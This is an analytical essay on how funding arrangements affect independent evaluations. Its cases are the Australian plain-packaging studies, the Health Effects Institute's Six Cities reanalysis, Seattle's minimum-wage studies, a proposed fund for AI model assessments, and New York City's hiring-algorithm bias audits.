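William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois, studied AI laws that American states and cities had already passed. They found that shareholders viewed these laws favourably, according to Gies College of Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025). Companies responded to the laws by hiring executives to watch for harm from AI and ensure compliance, which lowered the risk of fines and reassured investors. A forecast like Colorado's omits this effect because its model includes compliance only as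 a cost. Investors' approval does not show that the public gained, since shareholders might also welcome a law because it is mild or burdens a competitor.

In a second paper, the same three researchers found that AI laws harm innovation. They attribute much of the harm to the patchwork of state and local rules, which leaves companies unsure what they may do and hesitant to try new things. A trade association and a consumer group could therefore each quote whichever of the two papers supports its position.

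## Plain cigarette packs in Australia: one rule, two measured effects

Unlike Colorado's AI law, Australia's rule on cigarette packs came into force, and both supporters and opponents paid researchers to measure its effect. Since 1 December 2012, shops there have been allowed to sell tobacco only in plain packs of a standard design. Philip Morris International, a tobacco company, paid two economists, who found no evidence that the packs had reduced smoking. The Australian government paid another economist, who estimated that the packs had cut the smoking rate by about half a percentage point. All three used the same survey, in which the market research firm Roy Morgan asks about 4,500 Australians a month whether they smoke. The margins of error of the two results overlap, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

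### The papers that Philip Morris paid for

Ashok Kaul of Saarland University and Michael Wolf of the University of Zurich first studied minors, whom the law especially aimed to keep from smoking. *The (Possible) Effect of Plain Packaging on the Smoking Prevalence of Minors* (2014) used 41,438 interviews with Australians aged 14 to 17, from January 2001 to December 2013. The smoking rate in this group had fallen by about 0.44 percentage points a year, and a straight line fitted the decline well. Kaul and Wolf used this line as their baseline and looked for a drop below it after the packs changed.

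In the 13 months from December 2012, the smoking rate was below the line in seven months and above it in six. It averaged 0.41 points below the line, but it had already averaged 0.60 points below in the year before the rule. Kaul and Wolf also calculated a 90% confidence interval for each month's deviation from the line, and all 13 intervals included zero. They concluded that neither analysis gave any evidence of an effect. Later that year, in *The (Possible) Effect of Plain Packaging on Smoking Prevalence in Australia*, Kaul and Wolf (2014) studied everyone aged 14 and over. They found signs of a drop in December 2012 at a weak standard of significance, but no lasting effect.

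Tobacco companies made a stronger claim. Japan Tobacco International told a public consultation on plain packaging that the two papers had found "no effect on smoking prevalence, either among minors or adults".

Laverty and colleagues had already criticized the first version of the paper on minors in a letter to *The Lancet*. They wrote that because the period was so short and the sample so small, a failure to find an effect was "neither an unexpected nor a meaningful conclusion". They added that smoking would have had to fall by 1.25 points for the fall to be significant in this analysis. Kaul and Wolf called that figure unjustified and revised the paper to show that they could have detected much smaller falls.

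### How small a fall could the survey detect?

This was a dispute about statistical power, the probability that a study will find a significant effect if there is a real one of a given size. If 8% of minors smoke and a survey interviews 3,000 of them a year, the standard error of each year's rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 3,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two years has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A real fall of 0.5 points would then be about 0.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance, and the survey would miss it about eight times in nine. To detect it four times in five, the usual target, the survey would need about 46,000 minors a year, more than the 41,438 Roy Morgan interviewed over 13 years.

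Kaul and Wolf had 143 months of earlier data from which to estimate the trend, so they could do better than compare two single years. But only 2,874 of the interviews took place after the rule. About 6% of minors smoked by then, so even with perfect knowledge of the trend, the standard error would be √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,874), or about 0.44 points. In *Methodological Report on Kaul and Wolf's Working Papers* (2015), Ben Jann, a sociologist at the University of Bern, redid the analysis with the uncertainty of the trend included. He estimated that smoking among minors was 0.51 points below the trend after the rule, with a standard error of 0.65. The 95% margin of error is therefore 1.96 × 0.65, or 1.27 points, almost exactly the threshold that Laverty and colleagues had named.

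The 95% confidence interval around Jann's estimate runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 0.8. A fall of 1.8 points would mean that nearly a third of the minors who still smoked had stopped or never started. The data are therefore compatible with both a rule that did nothing and a very successful one. This is "no evidence of an effect" rather than "evidence of no effect", which would require an interval narrow enough to exclude every fall large enough to matter. Jann's estimate was itself a fall, and a model better suited to yes-or-no answers brought it close to significance, with a one-sided p-value of 0.062.

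Kaul and Wolf blurred the distinction themselves. They claim in their abstract that other reasonable methods would give results "even more indicative of an absence of any plain packaging effect", because those methods produce wider confidence intervals. A wider interval is more likely to include zero, but it is also consistent with larger effects, so it is weaker evidence of no effect.

Their revised paper put the power at 64% for a fall of half a point and 79% for a fall of one point, which was the median guess of 34 experts for the effect on adults after two years. These figures were high because the test was lenient. Kaul and Wolf would have counted the packs as effective if even one of the 13 monthly intervals lay entirely below zero. Each interval has a 5% chance of doing so by luck, so the chance for at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. In Jann's simulations, which the table summarises,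 it was 47%. He compared this test with a single test for the whole period, which gives a false alarm only 5% of the time.

| True fall in smoking among minors | Any-month test, immediate fall | Single test, immediate fall | Single test, fall that builds up over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| 1 point | 79% | 44% | 24% |
| 2 points | 97% | 92% | 58% |

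The percentages show how often each test would find that smoking had fallen. In a second set of simulations, which matched the survey data more closely, the single test did somewhat better and detected an immediate fall of one point 63% of the time. But a gradual fall is more plausible, because packaging works by slowly changing the image of smoking.

The paper on minors found no effect even with a lenient test, which is modest evidence against a large and sudden effect and very little evidence against a small one. By Jann's figures, the any-month test would find nothing 53% of the time if the packs had no effect, 37% of the time after an immediate fall of half a point, and 21% of the time after an immediate fall of one point. If no fall and a one-point fall seemed equally likely beforehand, the result lowers the probability of the one-point fall from 50% to 28%. The same calculation for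 a half-point fall lowers its probability only to 41%.

### The complaint to the University of Zurich

In January 2015 OxyRomandie, a Swiss anti-smoking group, asked the University of Zurich to retract both papers and listed seven errors and seven further issues. According to the complaint, which Tobacco Tactics (2020) hosts, the papers came out of a contract between the two professors, their universities, a consulting firm and Philip Morris. Kaul and Wolf published a reply within two weeks. The university then commissioned Jann, who had no ties to the tobacco industry or its opponents. It paid him at most 8,000 Swiss francs and agreed beforehand that his report would be public. He finished in just over three weeks.

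Jann agreed with OxyRomandie that the any-month test gets its power from false alarms. He also thought Kaul and Wolf should have said more about the weakness of their design, which had no comparison group. Without the rule, the decline in smoking might have levelled off as the smoking rate approached zero, or it might have sped up.

Jann rejected other complaints. OxyRomandie objected that the papers had not been peer reviewed, but economists routinely publish working papers first. It also wanted Kaul and Wolf to correct companies that misused their results, but Jann doubted that anyone could meet such an obligation. Another dispute was whether to test only for a fall in smoking or for a change in either direction. Kaul and Wolf had replied that researchers should not rule out discovering that plain packs increase smoking. Jann considered either choice defensible, but pointed out that Kaul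 and Wolf's own power calculations had counted only falls.

Jann found no fundamental flaw and advised the university not to retract the papers, but suggested adding a note about the controversy. He saw no sign that Philip Morris could have vetoed publication, although the data for the second paper had reached the authors through the company. He thought the greater danger of industry funding was that it influences which studies researchers carry out, and that unfavourable results often stay unpublished. The university did not want to judge its own professor, so it chose and paid Jann, an outsider, and for a small sum got an assessment that neither side could easily dismiss.

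### The government's estimate

The Australian Department of Health reviewed its own policy in the *Post-Implementation Review* (2016) and concluded that plain packaging was achieving its aim. For the central estimate, it hired Tasneem Chipty, an economist at the consultancy Analysis Group who was already Australia's expert witness in the World Trade Organization disputes over the rule. Her CV lists six submissions for Australia between March 2015 and February 2016, so she was working on the country's defence while she prepared the study. She disclosed this work. A finding that the packs had failed would have embarrassed the department and weakened the case she was helping to argue.

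Chipty (2016), in *Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure*, analysed 786,518 interviews with people aged 14 and over, conducted from January 2001 to September 2015. Her model predicts whether a person smokes from characteristics such as age, sex, education and income, from a straight-line trend, and from the tobacco policies in force at the time, including three tax rises and the 2006 picture warnings. For the 34 months after the rule, it predicted that 17.21% of people would smoke with the new packs and 17.77% without them. The difference is 0.55 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 1.01). Smoking fell by 2.2 points between the 34 months before the rule and the 34 months after it, so she attributed a quarter of the decline to the packs.

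Larger health warnings became compulsory on the same day as plain packaging, so "the packs" here means both changes. Chipty says she cannot separate their effects, and Kaul and Wolf could not either.

The extra data also add less than they appear to. The government's review stressed that Chipty had almost two more years of figures than Kaul and Wolf. But tobacco taxes rose in December 2013 and again in September 2014, and her model includes a separate lasting effect on smoking for each rise, so any further drop after November 2013 can be attributed to tax. Her estimate for the packs rests mainly on their first 12 months, nearly the same period that Kaul and Wolf examined. The later data mostly help to determine the trend.

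Since the period is almost the same, much of the disagreement must come from the baseline. Kaul and Wolf's second paper used only data from July 2004 onwards because the decline in smoking had sped up, so a straight line did not fit the whole period. When Jann extended the line back to 2001, the apparent effect of the packs grew and eventually became significant, but he attributed this growth to the poor fit. A straight line drawn through an accelerating decline is too high at the end, and the gap below it looks like the effect of a policy. Chipty's trend also starts in 2001. Her controls for tax rises and the changing population may remove the problem, since they can account for some of the acceleration, but readers cannot tell because none of the alternative models she lists starts later or allows the trend to curve.

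Chipty's estimate of 0.55 points seems surprisingly large given another of her calculations. She calculated that if the rule cut the number of young people who start smoking by 20% and raised the number who quit by 20%, smoking in the whole population would fall by only 0.07 points after one year and 0.18 after three. She used this to explain why the benefits should grow over time, but it also implies that most of the 0.55 points came from adults who quit or did not relapse, and that many of them reacted to the packs quickly.

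Jann's reanalysis of the data in Kaul and Wolf's second paper gives a fall of 0.15 points for the population aged 14 and over, with an interval from a fall of 0.69 to a rise of 0.38. Chipty's interval covers falls from 0.095 to 1.01. Any fall between about 0.1 and 0.7 points is compatible with both, so the two results do not contradict each other, even though only Chipty's is statistically significant.

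The department wanted a number of people as well as a percentage, so Chipty converted her estimate into 108,228 fewer smokers in her *Addendum to Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure* (2016). She gave no margin of error, but her confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 18,000 to 195,000 people. Her point estimate is also slightly too high because she subtracted percentages that she had already rounded. The unrounded figures give about 107,000.

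The Australian Government's review treated favourable and unfavourable evidence differently. Daily smoking in a large national survey fell from 15.1% in 2010 to 12.8% in 2013, and the department called this consistent with the rule working as intended. But smoking was already falling, so the drop was equally consistent with a rule that did nothing, as a consultancy hired by a tobacco company pointed out. Some state surveys showed rises, for example from 16.7% to 19.4% in South Australia between 2012 and 2013. The department replied that these samples were too small to measure such changes accurately, a fair objection that the critics of Kaul and Wolf had also made.

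The review relied partly on a reanalysis by Diethelm and Farley to rebut Kaul and Wolf. The reanalysis allowed for other tobacco policies and found a clear and significant fall. The review presents the critics as academic experts and emphasises peer review, but Pascal Diethelm had also signed OxyRomandie's complaint and co-written another critique that the review cites. The review's passage on Kaul and Wolf does not mention Jann, the assessor with no stake in the dispute.

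Both sides may have given statistical significance too much weight. The review estimated that complying cost the industry 73.87 million Australian dollars, based largely on one manufacturer's figures, which the department could not verify. It valued a fall in smoking of 0.07 points, spread over ten years, at 273 million dollars. If the value is proportional to the number of people who stop smoking, a fall of about 0.02 points would cover the cost. Neither Chipty nor Kaul and Wolf could have detected an effect anywhere near that small.

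### What an analysis plan would have settled

Much of this argument concerns choices the researchers made when they could already have seen the results. Kaul and Wolf chose July 2004 as the start of their second trend after looking at a graph. They also left December 2012, the month with the apparent drop, out of that paper's power calculations. Chipty used data from 2001 onward and excluded October and November 2012, when shops were selling both kinds of pack. All of them could give reasons, and Jann found that omitting December 2012 hardly mattered. But readers cannot know whether the researchers would have chosen differently if the results had gone the other way.

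Publishing an analysis plan in advance removes much of this doubt. Before the rule takes effect, researchers write down which outcome they will measure, in which age group, over which years, against what baseline and with which test. They also state the smallest effect that would matter and deposit the dated plan somewhere they cannot alter it. They can still run other analyses later if they label them as additions.

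Researchers could have written such a plan for Australia in 2012, when they already had more than 11 years of monthly data. A power calculation would have shown that a year of interviews with minors would probably miss a fall of half a point, so "no evidence of an effect" was the likely result whether or not the packs worked. The government could then have paid for a larger survey of teenagers, or the researchers could have waited for more data. According to OxyRomandie's complaint, Kaul and Wolf's proposal to Philip Morris also promised to study how many people take up smoking and how much smokers smoke. Their two papers cover only the share of people who smoke, and a public plan would have let readers ask about the other two measures.

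Open data and code would also have shortened the argument. Jann could reproduce Kaul and Wolf's estimates because the university gave him the sample size and smoking rate for every month, and he noted that anyone else could read these figures off the graphs in the papers. Chipty's model requires the individual survey answers, which her report does not contain. With those answers and her code, a critic could start the trend in 2004 and check whether the model still gives 0.55 points.

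A plan could not have supplied a comparison group. Jann would have preferred a law that began in only some states, so that researchers could compare trends between states, a method called difference-in-differences. Because Australia changed all its packs at once, researchers have to look for a comparison abroad, where taxes and anti-smoking campaigns differ. *Does Plain Packaging Regulation Reduce Smoking?* (2020), a post on a trade law blog, quotes a later difference-in-differences study which found that the packs did not reduce smoking beyond the existing trend. That conflicts with Chipty's conclusion, but whether it rules out a fall of half a point again depends on the margin of error.

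## The Health Effects Institute: industry and regulator share the cost

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a non-profit that pays outside scientists to study how air pollution affects health. American vehicle makers and the EPA set it up together in Boston in 1980. A 1977 change to the Clean Air Act had obliged the companies to test the health effects of their emissions, and by the late 1970s each side was relying on its own experts. Greenbaum (2022), who later became president of HEI, writes in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that the result was "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding.

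EPA has traditionally paid half of HEI's budget and vehicle and engine makers the other half, but the shares are no longer equal. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists $5.25 million from industry in the year to June 2025. EPA's grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million that year. The accounts do not break down the industry money by programme, but if all of it went to air pollution, EPA's share of that funding fell from 45% to about 30%. EPA also paid $5.1 million for a separate programme on oil and gas production. Of HEI's total income, EPA provided about 56% and industry about 40%.

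### Who decides what

The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must both accept the members of HEI's board. After that, the sponsors lose most of their control, because the board appoints two committees of scientists without seeking their approval.

The sponsors do influence the agenda, because HEI consults EPA and the companies, along with other organisations and scientists, before writing its research plan every five years. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes how studies are then chosen and reviewed. The Research Committee publishes a call for proposals, a temporary panel grades them for scientific quality, and the committee picks the studies it wants. The board checks that the selection was fair and gives final approval. The Research Committee supervises each study until the final report arrives. The Review Committee, which had no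 part in choosing or supervising the study, then examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, so that the Research Committee doesn't judge its own choices.

HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the result. The scientists may also write journal articles, but they must report to HEI every analysis they performed. HEI takes no position on policy. Its board fears that if it did, people would read later findings as support for a position HEI already held.

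The research agenda is still the weak point. Two funders with opposed interests will each resist a plan that favours the other, but neither will push for a study that both want to avoid. For example, EPA and the vehicle makers might both prefer not to learn that an expensive device they had agreed on does little to improve health.

GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed HEI in its early years and reported in *Air Quality Standards* (1986) that EPA and industry officials both called HEI's work credible and objective. Both groups were paying for the work, so their praise is weak evidence that the science was good. It is better evidence that two opponents trusted the same source, which was the purpose of the arrangement. EPA considered at least 44% of the research highly relevant to its current decisions, a modest share for an agency that was paying half.

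### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project checked other researchers' work. Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995 a study of 552,138 people, based on American Cancer Society data, found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted of 50 cities. EPA relied partly on these two studies when it set a new limit on fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across) in 1997.

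The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups attacked the studies, as Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* recounts. Critics suggested that smoking or lack of exercise might explain the deaths, and they wanted the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and, according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*, refused to give the data to industry lawyers. EPA negotiated a compromise under which HEI received the data instead. James Ware, a Harvard dean who had co-written the study and so had a reputation to protect, made the formal request.

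According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the reanalysis and excluded anyone who had taken part in the original studies. The nine included two critics, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had published doubts about the evidence. An advisory board included scientists from Mobil, EPA and the car workers' union. Thirteen teams applied, and the experts considered whether applicants had campaigned for or against the new limit, worked closely with the original researchers, or helped to write EPA's summary of the science. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. HEI presented the team's analysis plan for public comment in April 1998. The original researchers could explain their data and comment on the results, but they ran none of the new analyses.

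Krewski's team audited a sample of the records, repeated the original calculations, and then changed the assumptions to see whether the link between fine particles and deaths still held.

| What the team did | Link between fine particles and deaths |
|---|---|
| Repeated the Six Cities calculation | 28% more deaths (originally 26%) |
| Repeated the Cancer Society calculation | 18% more deaths (originally 17%) |
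| Added factors such as exercise, lung function and marital status | No material change |
| Assembled its own pollution data for the Cancer Society cities | Essentially the same |
| Allowed for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities study | Much weaker, but still statistically significant |
| Allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities | Weaker |
| Included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant | Weaker |

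The last two rows come from the Cancer Society data, since six cities are too few for such tests. Neighbouring cities share weather, industries and habits, so 154 of them provide less information than 154 unrelated places would. HEI's reviewers warned that the correction for this may have removed part of the real effect of fine particles, because the particles drift across whole regions.

If sulphur dioxide, or something that usually accompanies it, causes some of the deaths, a limit on fine particles alone will save fewer lives than the original studies suggested. Krewski's team concluded that the deaths "may be attributed to more than one component" of polluted air, and the reviewers agreed. HEI confirmed the studies that EPA had relied on, to the disadvantage of its industry sponsors, but it also published this finding, which complicated EPA's case.

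Truckinginfo, which covers the diesel-dependent trucking industry, reported the reanalysis as a vindication of EPA. A hostile Fox News column, *The EPA's Secret Science*, objected that 70,000 volunteers had collected the Cancer Society data from their own friends, relatives and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. This objection is fair, and reanalysing the same answers can't fully resolve it. If people misreported how much they exercised, the error carried over into the reanalysis by Krewski's team. The column also suggested that better data on exercise might change the result dramatically, but that was speculation.

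The dispute continued for years. Inside Climate News describes later attempts to neutralise the finding that fine particles kill, although HEI had affirmed it. Determined opponents remained unpersuaded despite HEI's shared funding, but that funding made it hard for them to keep claiming that Harvard's result depended on a miscalculation in data that nobody else could see.

### Checking whether rules worked

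HEI also pays for effect studies through its accountability research programme. One of these studies, HEI's *Impacts of Vehicle Emission Regulations and Local Congestion Policies on Birth Outcomes* (2025), contains both a positive and a null result. Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and his colleagues studied births in Texas from 1996 to 2016. They estimated that pregnant women's exposure to nitrogen dioxide, a gas in exhaust fumes, fell by more than half, while the distance driven fell by only about 9%. Traffic pollution was linked to poor birth outcomes throughout the period, but the link weakened as the air improved. Hystad and his colleagues took this as some evidence that two decades of national limits on exhaust fumes had helped.

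The null result was for local measures. New tolls and road improvements made no meaningful difference to the link between congestion and poor birth outcomes, but they had not significantly changed congestion either, so an effect on births was unlikely. The finding counts against those particular projects, but it does not show that less traffic would not help.

Like the Australian estimates, the positive result lacks a comparison group, because the national limits applied everywhere. HEI nevertheless wrote in its annual report that the limits "have likely helped", which is a little stronger than "some evidence". Vehicle makers helped pay for a study that supports rules that cost them money, which is a good sign for the arrangement. The null result is a weaker test of HEI's independence, because it embarrassed local road planners rather than either of HEI's main funders. A finding that one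 of EPA's own rules had failed would test it better.

### Seattle's two minimum wage studies

An agency that commissions a study alone keeps several powers that HEI's sponsors give up, and Seattle's government used some of them in 2017. The city was raising its minimum wage in steps from $9.47 an hour to $15, a policy closely associated with Mayor Ed Murray, and had paid a University of Washington team to study the effects. According to *A New Study Has Some Bad News* (Reilly 2017), the team reported on 26 June that low-wage workers had lost an average of $125 a month in 2016. Their hours had fallen by about 9%.

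Six days earlier, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, had published a study that found pay in Seattle's restaurants had risen without a loss of jobs. They disclosed on its title page that they had prepared it at the mayor's request, according to the news site IVN. The mayor's office had known the unflattering study was coming and approached other researchers, according to HeraldNet's *Dueling studies renew debate over Seattle's $15 minimum wage*.

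Seattle Weekly obtained messages showing that the mayor's staff and Michael Reich, who led the Berkeley study, planned its release and press coverage together (*Emails Show Mayor's Office and Berkeley Economist Coordinated Release*). In one message, an adviser to the mayor did not want Reich's "positive news to serve as a teaser" for the Washington study (*Emails show Seattle mayor worked to undermine $15 minimum wage study*, Washington Examiner). The mayor's office also asked Reich to critique that study. He received an advance copy on 21 June, and his memo (Reich 2017, in *UC Berkeley and the UW reports*) was ready for release at 5 a.m. on the day the study came out.

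The emails do not show which study was right. Both teams used a synthetic control, which compares Seattle with a blend of other places whose combined past resembles Seattle's. But they measured different things, according to slides for the Utah Legislature. The Berkeley team counted jobs in restaurants and other food businesses. It estimated that a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised pay in fast-food and similar restaurants by about 2.3% and reduced jobs there by 0.6%, which is not statistically significant. The Washington team studied low-wage workers at single-site businesses, using state payroll records that include hours.

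The best argument for the Washington study is that employers can cut shifts without dismissing anyone, which a count of jobs would miss. Seattle Met's *Policy Wonk* reported that Reich, defending his own side, pointed out that the Washington estimate was three times as large as one by David Neumark, a well-known critic of minimum wages. An effect that large might mean that something else had reduced low-wage work, such as a local boom in which employers were raising pay anyway. The Washington study also left out businesses with several branches, which may find it easier than a single café to absorb higher wages.

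Seattle's arrangement worked in one respect, because the city did not suppress the study it had paid for. But the mayor's office could learn of an unfavorable result in advance, obtain a more favorable one, and have that one publicized first. Under HEI's procedure, the same reviewers would have examined both studies and published their criticisms alongside the findings. An agency whose reputation depended on an AI rule would have the same temptations as the mayor.

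### A common fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Koivula and Tlaie worry that many evaluators are small and depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, so no company could reward a lenient one with more work. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. An evaluator that works with a single company would have to stop working with that company after a set period, and evaluators could report interference through a protected channel.

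Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. The formula needs some work, because a company that rents its computing power has little capital spending and would pay almost nothing.

They want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, to provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. That fund makes research grants and does not assign evaluators to companies. It chose its latest grants from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

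| | Health Effects Institute | AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | EPA and industry | AI companies, possibly with philanthropists | Four AI companies and philanthropists |
| Who governs | A board that EPA and industry both accept | An independent non-profit | The Frontier Model Forum |
| What it pays for | Studies of pollution and of rules | Assessments of companies' models | Research on AI safety |
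| Money | $13.3 million of income in a year | About $10 million to $50 million per large company | Just over $10 million since 2023 |

HEI is a closer precedent for studying the effects of AI rules than for assessing models. It studies pollution, so no carmaker passes or fails, whereas an AI evaluator's report may delay one company's product. However, in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors of individual factories were paid from a common pool. HEI is also slow. The reanalysis took three years, during which an AI company would have replaced the model several times. And Harvard handed over its data partly to clear its name. A company with something to hide would want to keep its records closed, and the fund could not force it to open them just by paying the evaluator.

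### Control of the pool, and contributors who leave

One objection is that the industry would end up running the pool, and the AI Safety Fund's history supports this worry. At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the fund independently, which Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent. But according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The companies' own association thus gained control without needing to plan it. HEI's rules offer better protection, because EPA can refuse a board that it considers too friendly to the companies. The proposed AI fund has no payer with an opposing interest, so it would need to give that power to somebody else, such as a public body.

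The small number of leading AI companies is a harder problem. Nineteen vehicle and engine companies sponsor HEI's research programme, so if they and two oil industry supporters paid equal amounts, each would provide about 2% of its income. Four AI companies paying equally would each provide 25% of the fund. If contributions were tied to spending, and one company paid $50 million while three others paid $10 million each, the largest contributor would supply 62.5%, and the fund's managers would know that it could not survive if that company left. A cap on each company's share would help, but the fund would then have less money or need another source.

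Governments can also withdraw support. EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The award database HigherGov lists a grant of $15 million for the five years from September 2025, a cut of 40% before inflation. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025. Its net assets have fallen from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, and it could not continue at that rate for long. An AI fund would need enough reserves to finish its current assessments if a major contributor left.

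Contributors are more likely to stay if leaving saves them nothing. HEI had this advantage at the start because the law already required vehicle makers to test their emissions, and they would have had to pay for research anyway. A legal duty to be assessed would give AI companies a similar reason to stay in a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires independent assessments in some circumstances. They also hope that insurers will charge assessed companies less.

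A compulsory levy would give evaluators more independence, since a company could not stop paying because it disliked a finding. Funding from general taxation would remove the companies' money altogether. Under either, a government might still be able to order a second study when it disliked the first, as Seattle could, unless the law let a board that the government does not control choose the evaluators and decide when to publish.

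## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: audits paid for by the audited

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or the software's vendor hires and pays the auditor, whereas a common fund would stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

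### Which hiring tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It does not cover software that only searches for people who might apply. The job must be at least partly based at an office in the city, or be a remote job attached to such an office.

Coverage also depends on how the employer uses the score. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, the law does not apply. If the employer instead gives the interview and references 30% each, the law applies, even though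 the score's weight has not changed. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

### The bias audit and the impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get an interview, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. The auditor compares the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Asian women and Black men.

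Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and invites investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The city's own worked example shows how much one applicant can change a small group's ratio. Of the example's 2,571 applicants, 17 were Native American women, and the tool selected 7 of them. Their ratio was 0.789, the only one below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more, it would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%, so the auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8. Leaving out such noisy figures is defensible, but the smallest minorities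 may then never get a ratio. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, from which a determined reader could work out the ratio.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss disparities at the top of the list, where employers do most of their hiring. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, meaning the two shares are equal. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

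Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the ratios, the number of applicants and the source of the data. The summary must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 per day.

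### An independent auditor whom the client pays

DCWP's rule defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment". It disqualifies anyone who helped make, sell or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own product.

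This definition excludes shareholders and employees but leaves the client in control of most other things. Since the law requires a new audit every year, a strict auditor risks losing next year's fee. An experiment in Gujarat had removed this incentive for some factory auditors years before the city passed its law. The client also supplies the data, and may restrict them to one region or period if the summary explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. In practice, the auditor has to settle both with the client. Wright and colleagues add that most employers lease their tools, so employers and their auditors usually can't examine the vendor's software or training data.

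Two audits that companies arranged before the city passed its law had very different terms. In one, pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms, paid academics at Northeastern University to examine its software under a contract that let them publish what they found. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountability done well. The academics requested information, pymetrics provided it, and the company had a chance to update its software before any sanction. The academics had more access than an outsider would have had, and the right to publish protected them against the most obvious kind of pressure. But four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli, so the audit paper is better read as a joint project than as an outsider's assessment.

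HireVue, which sells video-interview software, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, and in January 2021 it publicised the consultancy's work as evidence that HireVue's assessments were fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it covered only one narrow use of the software. The audit had not examined the analysis of candidates' faces, which had drawn most of the criticism of HireVue. The consultancy may well have answered its narrow question correctly. As with Meta's election studies, the problem was how the company described someone else's findings.

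Local Law 144 would have helped a little with HireVue's problem, because it requires employers to publish the actual ratios, not just a favourable summary. It does not give auditors the right to publish that pymetrics gave the academics. Only the employer has to publish the results, and if it fails to, the law does not require the auditor to disclose them.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

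Wright and colleagues, most of them from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, studied what job seekers could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

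| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops and warehouses. It probably overstates how common published audits were, because the researchers added employers whose audits they already knew about to the list they sampled from. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants.

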